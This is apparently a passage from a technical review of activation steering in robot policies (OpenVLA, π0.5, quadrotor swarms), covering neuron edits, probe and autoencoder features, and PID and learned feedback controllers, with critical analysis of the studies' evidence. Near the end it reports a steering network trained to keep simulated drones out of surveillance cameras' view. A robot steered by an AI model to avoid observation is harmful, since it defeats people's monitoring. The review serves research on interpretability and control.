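Häon and colleagues conclude that concepts such as "slow" are "causally linked to robot actions that express these concepts". The edits changed the model's output, so the neurons have a causal effect on predicted actions and, for height, on the real arm. It is less certain that the *concept* explains the effect, because only "slow" and "low" worked. An edit that mildly damages the model might produce the same results, since a disrupted policy is more likely to hesitate than to move faster and lift higher.

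The random neurons are meant to rule this out, but they may not be a fair comparison. If the published neuron numbers run through the 18 layers in order, as they do for OpenVLA, then 21 of the 24 chosen neurons are in layers 15 to 17. Six neurons drawn at random from the whole model would include, on average, one from those layers. Since edits to early layers had little effect on the arm in simulation, a random group made up mostly of neurons from those layers would probably do little whatever words it promoted. Häon and colleagues also used the same six random neurons throughout, so we don't know how much the effect varies between random groups.

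They suggest that "fast" and "high" had no effect because the model already treats its normal movements as fast and high. Comparing the unedited arm with the fast and high demonstrations would be a simple way to check this.

### Edits along a probe's direction

A linear probe is fitted to data about the robot instead of words. Buurmeijer and colleagues found that probes could read the gripper's position well and its next movement less well, then used the probes' weights to edit the model's activations. If a probe at one layer predicts a movement as $\hat y = W \cdot x + b$, adding a positive multiple of $W$ to the activations $x$ raises the prediction by a given amount with the smallest possible change to $x$.

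They first tested edits of fixed size, adding $\alpha W$ at one layer at a time in π0 and π0-FAST and measuring the model's output over 50 simulated episodes. For all six dimensions of movement and rotation, a larger $\alpha$ generally produced a larger change, which is better evidence of control than a single extreme value. The edits had less effect in later layers, the reverse of what Häon and colleagues found for "up". This may be because activations grow from layer to layer, which makes an edit of fixed size relatively smaller. It may also be because each probe's direction is learned from the layer being edited, so it doesn't depend on being close to the output.

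A fixed edit shifts every prediction by the same amount. If the predictions are spread out, some will still miss the target while others overshoot. For tests in the closed loop, Buurmeijer and colleagues therefore kept the direction fixed but calculated the size from the probe's current reading. To keep a prediction below a limit $y_{\max}$, they add

$$u = (y_{\max} - \hat y)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}$$

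when $\hat y$ is above the limit, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the probe predicts a lift of 0.14 metres, the limit is 0.10 and $\lVert W\rVert^2$ is 4. The edit is then $-0.01W$, which lowers the reading by exactly 0.04. The formula guarantees the new reading, but not that the arm will follow it.

In simulation, the arm mostly followed the probe edits. π0.5 had to lift objects either at most 0.10 metres or at least 0.20 metres while carrying them. Over 100 runs per method, the edits greatly increased the share of runs that met the limit, and task success stayed high. Asking for the lift height in the instruction instead had almost no effect.

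Buurmeijer and colleagues also tested edits to the word-based neurons. These kept the lift under the upper limit in about 74% of runs but never produced the higher lift. This matches the UR5 results, where "low" worked and "high" did not, although the model was different and the researchers were independent. The probe edits made the same model lift higher, which weakens the suggestion that it already moves as high as it can. The word labels apparently don't identify whatever in the model raises the arm.

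Simply limiting the commanded height also worked well, with a 4-centimetre safety margin for the higher lift. Editing the network may therefore offer no practical advantage for a quantity that an engineer can read off the commands. The probe result is still evidence that a direction that tracks lift can also drive it.

### Features for hovering and carrying

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder finds features without labels, and people work out afterwards what each one tracks. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained autoencoders on π0.5 and OpenVLA. In the π0.5 layer they edited, their classifier classified only 32 of 2,044 features as general. The rest mostly respond to particular scenes or demonstrations in the training data.

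Two of the general features track the gripper's position relative to an object or goal. Feature 128 activates when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp and strengthens as the object moves towards the centre of the wrist camera's view. Feature 1902 is active while the arm carries an object and strengthens roughly in proportion to how close the arm is to the goal.

Swann and colleagues tested each feature in three tasks, adding its direction to the activations from the tenth step onwards. With feature 128, the arm moved to the object and hovered above it without picking it up. With feature 1902, the arm skipped the object and went straight to the goal, in one case pushing a basket out of the way.

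In the second result, raising feature 1902 made the arm behave as it normally does while carrying something. If the model used this feature only to measure distance to the goal, raising it should have made the arm stop early, just as raising the speed neuron in the invented cruise controller made the car brake. The feature seems to signal to later layers which stage of the task the arm has reached, and the model then produces the movement for that stage.

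Both edits stopped the robot from completing its task, so they show that editing can influence behaviour, but they are not useful controls. They are also the successful cases, and Swann and colleagues report that many features with a clear meaning had little or unpredictable effect when used for steering. Adding a memorised feature sometimes drove the arm in a particular direction and sometimes seemed to make it repeat a demonstration.

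### Which features the task needs

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) measured how removing features affected task success in five vision-language-action models. Depending on the model, removing a single feature made no difference in 28% to 92% of feature-task combinations, probably because other features carry the same information. In π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, however, many single features were critical. In most layers of the part of these models that generates movements, at least 40% of removals lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points or more.

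On a set of tasks with different objects, Grant and colleagues removed a π0.5 feature chosen for its link to a concept, and the success rate stayed at 93%. Removing a feature chosen for its link to the arm's movement, rotation and grip lowered the rate by 14 percentage points. In this case, success depended more on the movement feature than on the concept feature.

Stronger edits can ruin the task altogether, as when multiplying features by −3 cut π0.5's success rate by 84 points.

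Some of the damage in such experiments can come from the autoencoder itself. When Grant and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction at any layer but the last, the model failed every task. Jin and colleagues had found much the same, and attributed it to small errors changing which discrete step the model chooses. A version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements still succeeded 99.2% of the time, which supports this explanation.

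But continuous output is not always enough. π0.5 plans 50 actions at once, and when an autoencoder reconstructed only the average activation over all 50 positions, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. Swann and colleagues also average over positions, but their edits avoid this loss because they add a direction to the original activations instead of replacing them with a reconstruction.

### Replaying another task's activations

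Grant and colleagues also copied activations from one task into another to test whether π0.5 directs the arm to an object or to a fixed place. They recorded the model's activations during task A, then substituted them for its activations while it ran with the scene and instruction of task B. The arm moved as it would in task A in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes and completed task B in only 2.6%. Random directions of the same size made neither path more likely than the other.

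Grant and colleagues then repeated this on a real robot arm and moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 trials the arm went to the recorded position, whereas with the unedited model it went to the object. They conclude that the model stores movements as paths to absolute coordinates.

The experiment doesn't establish that, because of where the researchers made the edit. The part of π0.5 that generates movements has 18 layers, and they overwrote all 50 action positions in the last two, so no later layer could use information about the scene to correct the path. On the real arm they also reused the random noise from which the model builds its actions, so the edit came close to playing back a recording. A played-back movement would miss a displaced object even if the model had originally used visual input about the object to generate that movement.

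A model edited at an early layer may still use the scene to choose its actions. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler, then added a single direction for the missing instruction at layer 2 of the part that processes images and text. The model completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 6 when they added a random direction. Repeating the test with the object in a new place would show whether the edited model can still find it.

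### Speed in traffic forecasts

Fixed edits look most precise in models that only predict movement. In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) studied models that forecast where each road user will go from road users' recent paths, a map and the state of the traffic lights. They found a direction for speed by extracting the main pattern in the differences between activations for fast and slow traffic. They did the same for acceleration and for left and right turns, then refined the directions with a sparse autoencoder.

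Within a range of ±50%, the forecast speed changed almost in proportion to the strength of the edit. A setting of −50 lowered the speed by about 50%. The correlation between the setting and the change in speed was 0.993 with the autoencoder and 0.988 without it, so the autoencoder added little precision.

Some directions for different features were nearly parallel before refinement. The angle between the speed and acceleration directions was only 11.5 degrees, and the angle between speed and the direction from "pedestrian" to "vehicle" was 10.9 degrees. An edit for speed was therefore almost the same as an edit that changes a pedestrian into a vehicle. In one example, raising the speed of a car about to turn right also changed its route.

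Here, better tracking of speed did go along with more predictable control. Taş and Wagner trained the same kind of model on two datasets. In the first model, a probe identified the speed class with an accuracy of 0.945, and a straight line explained 97% of the variation in the edit's effect. In the second, the accuracy was 0.753 and the line explained 28%. The difference is in the direction we would expect, but two models are too few to establish a rule.

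They also used the edit to correct forecasts. They slowed the recorded traffic to about half its original speed, which made the forecasts much too fast. A setting of −50 reduced the average error of the best forecast from 3.27 to 1.17 metres. The test was favourable because they knew the size of the change in advance and could choose the matching setting.

Forecasting is a weaker test than control because a forecast doesn't move the car. The next input stays the same however wrong the edited forecast is, so errors can't build up and the model can't counteract the edit.

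The other reason is that editing a direction that tracks speed is likely to have an effect of the expected sign in a forecasting model. Such a model should usually predict a high speed when it receives one, so raising a neuron that tracks speed should raise the forecast. A controller often has to respond to a high speed by slowing down, as the invented cruise controller does when it brakes, so the same kind of edit could fail or backfire in a model that drives.

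## Edits adjusted by feedback as the robot moves

A fixed edit has to suit every moment of a run, from crossing open space to closing the gripper on a cup. Researchers can instead measure the robot's speed or height at each step and adjust the edit accordingly. This feedback can control a robot much more precisely, but it can also compensate for a poor choice of neurons, so success is weaker evidence that the choice was good.

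### Why a constant edit misses its target

Suppose we want the invented cruise controller to hold a speed of 1.5. Its neuron $h$ copies the car's speed and reduces the engine's push, so we subtract 0.5 from $h$. On a level road, the car settles at 1.5. On a hill that takes 0.3 off the push, it settles at 1.2, because the car needs more push but the edit is still 0.5.

Overwriting $h$ is worse because it cuts off the controller's own feedback. With $h$ held at 0.5, the car keeps accelerating on flat ground but keeps slowing down on a hill that subtracts 0.6 from the push.

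Li and colleagues used a PID controller to make ANYmal hold a heading. The controller recalculates the strength of the edit, $\alpha_t$, at every step as the sum of three terms: $K_P$ times the current error $e_t$ (the target minus the measured value), $K_I$ times the total of all errors so far, and $K_D$ times the latest change in the error.

In the car, we subtract $\alpha_t$ from $h$. With the proportional term alone and $K_P = 4$, the car settles at 1.40 on the level and 1.34 on the hill with a drag of 0.3. It can't settle at 1.5, because the edit would be zero at that speed and the car would slow down again. A larger $K_P$ narrows the gap, but at $K_P = 20$ each correction overshoots by more than the last.

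The integral term removes the remaining error by growing while the car is too slow, until it supplies the 0.5 needed on the level or the 0.8 needed on the hill. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. As the car's speed approaches 1.5, the error shrinks, so this term weakens the edit and reduces overshoot. It also amplifies measurement noise, so engineers usually keep $K_D$ small.

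If an edit has the wrong sign, feedback makes the problem worse. If we trust the perfect correlation between $h$ and speed, and *add* $4e_t$ to $h$, the car slows from 1 to 0.8 in one step. The larger error then makes the next edit larger, so the speed drops to 0.54 and keeps falling.

The same mathematics applies to text. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen, 2025) shows that popular ways of steering language models are forms of proportional control, and that adding integral and derivative terms improves them. A language model has no body, so momentum and changes of slope don't affect these edits.

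### Ten neurons and a target speed

In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) applied PID control to OpenVLA with a method called CTRL-STEER. Like Häon and colleagues, they chose neurons by the words each neuron promotes. They searched for the five neurons closest to each of the words "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward", removed those with mixed meanings by hand, and kept ten.

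At every step, the PID controller overwrites all ten neurons with the same value, which Babu and colleagues limited to between 0 and 20. The target speed was 30 centimetres per second, and the target height was twice the gripper's starting height. The unedited arm never reached either target.

If the ten neurons include some for "up" and some for "down", the controller promotes both words at once and can change only how strongly it does so. The proportional term is also strongest at the wrong time, when the arm is stationary and the gripper is closing on an object. The speed error is then 30, compared with 10 when the arm moves at 20 centimetres per second, so the term is three times as strong.

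A second version replaces the PID rule with a small network that sets a separate value for each neuron. Babu and colleagues trained one network per task with proximal policy optimisation, starting from the PID controller's outputs. The reward was the arm's current height or speed plus a bonus for completing the task. The network receives the ten neurons' activations, their latest changes, its own previous edit and the fraction of the episode elapsed. It doesn't receive the measured speed or height, so it cannot correct an error in either as directly as the PID controller does.

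They tested each version on 40 simulated LIBERO tasks, with 20 runs per task. The table shows their results averaged over the four groups of tasks.

| Edit | Average height | Success, height edits | Average speed | Success, speed edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 m | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s | 71.4% |
| Fixed at 5 | 0.79 m | 70.8% | 14.4 cm/s | 71.6% |
| Fixed at 10 | 0.79 m | 71.3% | 14.1 cm/s | 57.9% |
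| Fixed at 20 | 0.76 m | 27.4% | 12.3 cm/s | 1.8% |
| PID controller | 0.79 m | 71.0% | 14.3 cm/s | 72.5% |
| Learned controller | 0.79 m | 73.9% | 14.2 cm/s | 76.1% |

Babu and colleagues emphasise the success rates. The model completed 71.37% of runs without edits. A strong fixed edit reduced this to as little as 1.8%, but with the learned controller it completed 73.88% when steering height and 76.12% when steering speed.

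But the controllers didn't steer the arm. With a target of 30 centimetres per second, the average speed stayed at about 14. Pauses for grasping lower the average, but even in the fastest moments the speed was about 23 centimetres per second, with or without edits. The arm's height didn't change either. A fixed edit of 5 preserved success as well as the PID controller did, so the collapse at 20 shows that strong edits do damage, not that feedback is needed to prevent it.

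The PID edits may have been too weak. If the program measures speed in centimetres per second, the published gain of $K_P = 4$ and an error of 16 give a proportional term of 64. The controller would then stay at its limit of 20 and presumably fail as often as the fixed edit did. If the program uses metres per second, the proportional term is 0.64, and with $K_I = 0.5$ the integral term adds about 1.6 over the 20-step control horizon. The total of about 2.2 is smaller than any of the fixed edits and fits the results much better.

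The learned controller's higher success rate is hard to attribute to steering, since the controller was trained on each task and rewarded for completing it. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 2 percentage points between two sets of 800 runs, so the gain of 2.5 points for height could easily be chance, and the gain of 4.75 points for speed is borderline.

When the arm had to put a mug in a microwave, the unedited model, the best fixed edit, the PID controller and the learned controller all succeeded half the time over 20 runs. Babu and colleagues illustrate their method with an example from this task that gives a different impression. In it, the unedited model keeps the mug too low, a fixed edit lifts it into the top of the microwave, and the learned controller places it correctly.

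Their measure of sustained height can also mislead. It adds up the height above a threshold over the whole run, so an arm that gets stuck in the air until time runs out scores well. When they applied a fixed edit of 20 to another model, X-VLA, the score rose from 162 to 627 even though average height fell slightly and success dropped from 59% to 25%.

The results were better on simulated tasks based on BridgeData V2, a collection of robot demonstrations. The learned controller raised the average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 centimetres per second, about a third of the way to 30, and success rose from 40% to 48.9%. A fixed edit of 20 made the arm faster, at 25.2, but cut success to 14.9%. These tasks involved a trade-off between speed and success, and the learned controller handled it better than the fixed edit did.

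### Can a model know its speed from one image?

Babu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for using feedback. OpenVLA keeps no memory between steps and receives only the current observation, but speed depends on how position changes from one step to the next. They argue that the model therefore cannot compute speed in a single pass, so a neuron's correlation with speed doesn't imply that the neuron can control speed.

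*OpenVLA* (2024) lists among the model's limitations that it accepts only one image at a time, with no measurements of the robot's body and no history. If the arm passes the same point at 5 centimetres per second in one run and 20 in another, and the two images are identical, every neuron has the same activation in both runs, so no neuron's activation can indicate the arm's speed.

A neuron can still correlate with speed over a whole run. If the arm usually crosses open space at 20 centimetres per second and approaches objects at 5, a neuron that responds to the distance between gripper and object will track speed well. Raising its activation might make the model act as if the object were further away, which could change more than the arm's speed. This supports the conclusion that a neuron's correlation with speed is a poor guide to what editing it will do.

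However, neurons in OpenVLA could still control speed. The model outputs the gripper's next movement. If the robot acts 20 times per second, a movement of 1 centimetre per step gives a speed of 20 centimetres per second. A neuron that made every movement 50% longer would raise the speed to 30, even though it would carry no information about how fast the arm was already moving. Häon and colleagues found "slow" neurons that shortened the predicted steps of a different model, and these may work the same way. Memory matters more for smoothness, because a smooth movement has to match the one before it.

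The argument better supports measuring speed outside the model, because OpenVLA cannot directly detect that the arm is moving too slowly. A controller that measures speed gives it that information.

It applies to few of the other policies in which researchers have looked for speed neurons. Li and colleagues' driving policy receives the car's speed and heading, and the Ant's policy receives the velocity of its torso. A neuron in such a policy can copy speed directly from the input. If a policy receives the last two positions instead, the speed is

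$$v_t = \frac{x_t - x_{t-1}}{\Delta t},$$

which a first-layer neuron can calculate with two weights of equal size and opposite sign. Recurrent policies can carry the earlier position forward in memory.

Some vision-language-action models also avoid this limitation. The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) lists joint velocities, and sometimes gripper velocity, among the measurements that such models can receive. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) finds that a short history of the robot's own state improves a model's control, while a long history makes it worse. In all these cases a neuron can track the actual speed, but changing that neuron may have no effect on the speed, or the opposite effect, as in the cruise controller.

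### Making a drone respond to danger earlier

The first feedback-based edits to a quadrotor policy responded to danger rather than to speed error. In *Latent Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to detect activations that tend to occur within 250 steps of a collision. When the classifier flags three steps in a row, a second small network predicts the activations ten steps closer to a crash, and the program substitutes them for the current ones. The policy then reacts as if the danger were closer and starts avoiding it earlier.

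This works like the neuron in the cruise controller that makes the car brake when we raise its activation. A danger signal normally correlates with collisions, but amplifying it reduces them.

In 2,600 simulated set-ups where the original policy had crashed, the edits reduced collisions from 5,623 to 583. Picking set-ups that ended in a crash favours almost any edit that changes the flight path. But this selection can't explain the whole effect, because collisions also fell substantially when Das and colleagues added random noise and compared the edited and unedited policies over ten repeats.

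Steering sparse autoencoder units that correlated with unsafe flight left 2,896 collisions. Two methods that only compressed and restored the activations, without targeting particular units, left 3,355 and 3,766. Much of the benefit of steering the correlated units may therefore have come from disturbing a flight that was heading for a crash.

The successful edit changed only the layer's activations about neighbouring drones and obstacles. Also replacing the activations about the drone's own motion raised the number of collisions to 67,951, twelve times as many as with no edit.

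### A network that learns how to edit

In their 2026 study, Das and colleagues extended this approach to follow a chosen velocity. They used the sparse autoencoder features whose correlations with velocity and speed were the most stable across flights, then trained a small steering network to edit those features at every step. For feature $j$ with activation $\ell_j$, the edit is

$$\ell'_j = m_j\,\ell_j + c_j.$$

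The steering network sets the scale $m_j$ between 0.5 and 10 and the shift $c_j$ between −0.1 and 0.1. For example, a feature value of 0.2 becomes 0.55 with a scale of 3 and a shift of −0.05. The decoder turns the edited features back into activations, and the unchanged later layers of the policy calculate the thrust of the four rotors.

Each drone had to follow a velocity that varied along its route while avoiding obstacles and reaching its goal. The steering network received the difference between the actual and desired velocity, the drone's position and goal, recent values of the features, and its previous edit. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with penalties for velocity errors and collisions. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated environments with eight drones each.

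| Method | Velocity error (m/s) | Runs without collision | Final distance from goal (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.322 | 99.0% | 0.46 |
| Fixed edit to one feature | 0.305 | 99.0% | 0.56 |
| Probe-based edit | 0.294 | 99.0% | 0.59 |
| Learned scaling only | 0.318 | 98.8% | 0.50 |
| Learned shifts only | 0.129 | 80.6% | 1.20 |
| Learned scaling and shifts | 0.085 | 98.7% | 0.46 |
| Learned change to rotor thrusts | 0.269 | 87.7% | 3.17 |

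The full method cut the velocity error by almost three-quarters with little cost to safety. Unlike CTRL-STEER on LIBERO, it clearly steered the robots.

Scaling alone may have had so little effect because most features are zero most of the time, and scaling leaves them at zero. Shifts can switch a feature on, but they change it by the same amount whether its natural signal is weak or strong. Combining the two lets the network amplify a signal that is already there and add one where there is none.

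The fixed edit was bound to do poorly on this task because the desired velocity keeps changing and a constant edit cannot adjust to it. The gap between 0.305 and 0.085 therefore reflects the benefit of both knowing the desired velocity and learning how to edit. A PID controller that used the same velocity error to shift the same features would help separate the two.

The network in the last row gives a fairer comparison because it had the same inputs, reward and amount of training, but changed the rotor thrusts instead of the features. It tracked velocity less well and left the drones more than 3 metres from their goals on average. Editing the features may work better because the later layers still convert the edited activations into coordinated thrusts. In their driving experiment, Li and colleagues did not compare a neuron edit with an equally convenient change to the output.

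Das and colleagues also used their method to make groups of four drones fly in a square. The error in the shape fell from 0.280 to 0.086, and 98.5% of runs had no collisions. They also ran the formation task on four real Crazyflie quadrotors, with all the networks on board and no further training. With the edits, the drones stayed together around an obstacle that had split the group without them, but the team reports only example flights, not success rates.

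### What success shows about the chosen neurons

A strong controller may succeed by editing almost any neurons that have some influence on behaviour. Suppose raising feature A by one unit adds 1 to a car's throttle and 1 to its steering, while raising feature B by one unit adds 1 to the throttle and subtracts 1 from the steering. Neither is a speed feature, and neither has to correlate with speed. But raising both by 0.5 adds 1 to the throttle and leaves the steering unchanged.

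The same holds for a quadrotor. Suppose small shifts $c$ to $k$ features change the four rotor thrusts by $Bc$, where $B$ is a $4 \times k$ matrix. The steering network can then produce any small change in the thrusts as long as four columns of $B$ are linearly independent. Features picked at random would usually meet this condition if they affected the thrusts at all. The choice of features still matters in practice, because weak features may need larger shifts than the limits allow, and features with other roles may upset the quadrotor's balance.

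A steering network can pursue a goal that the policy's features don't represent, as one of Das and colleagues' tasks shows. They added surveillance cameras to the simulated room and trained a steering network to keep the drones out of view. The original policy had never encountered cameras and received no information about them, so none of its features could track one. Das and colleagues therefore picked features that correlated with sideways movement, speed and distance from obstacles. Exposure to the cameras still fell by 68%. The steering network received the cameras' positions relative to the drone and used the features only to change the flight path.

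A feature's correlation with a behaviour was a poor predictor of what a simple edit would do. Adding a constant amount of the feature most associated with formation flying raised the formation error from 0.280 to 0.466, and only 22.3% of runs avoided collisions. The features became useful for this task when a trained network computed the changes to them.

To test whether their selection of features helped, Das and colleagues let the steering network edit all 30 activations directly, without the autoencoder. The formation error rose to 0.797, and they conclude that it helps to restrict edits to a small set of relevant features. But the experiment removed both the autoencoder and the correlation-based selection, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. It also let the network edit activations related to the drone's own motion, and their 2025 study had already found that editing those causes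 crashes. A small set of features chosen without regard to correlation might have avoided the same problem.

To measure how much selecting features by correlation helps, the researchers could keep the autoencoder, draw the same number of features at random, and train a new steering network with the same reward and amount of practice. They could repeat this with several random sets and with the features that have the lowest correlations. They should compare collisions, edit size and learning speed as well as final error, because well-chosen features might need less training to reach the same result.

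Results from language models suggest that random baselines can be surprisingly strong. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of autoencoders at random values and trained the rest. These autoencoders scored 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. An edit can therefore succeed even when training has not found the features that the model uses.

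Feedback can also help without any edit to neurons. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) describes a method that keeps rewriting a robot's instruction as the scene changes, which worked better than rewriting it once. Comparing a feedback-controlled neuron edit only with a fixed one therefore cannot show how much of any gain comes from the choice of neurons and how much from feedback.
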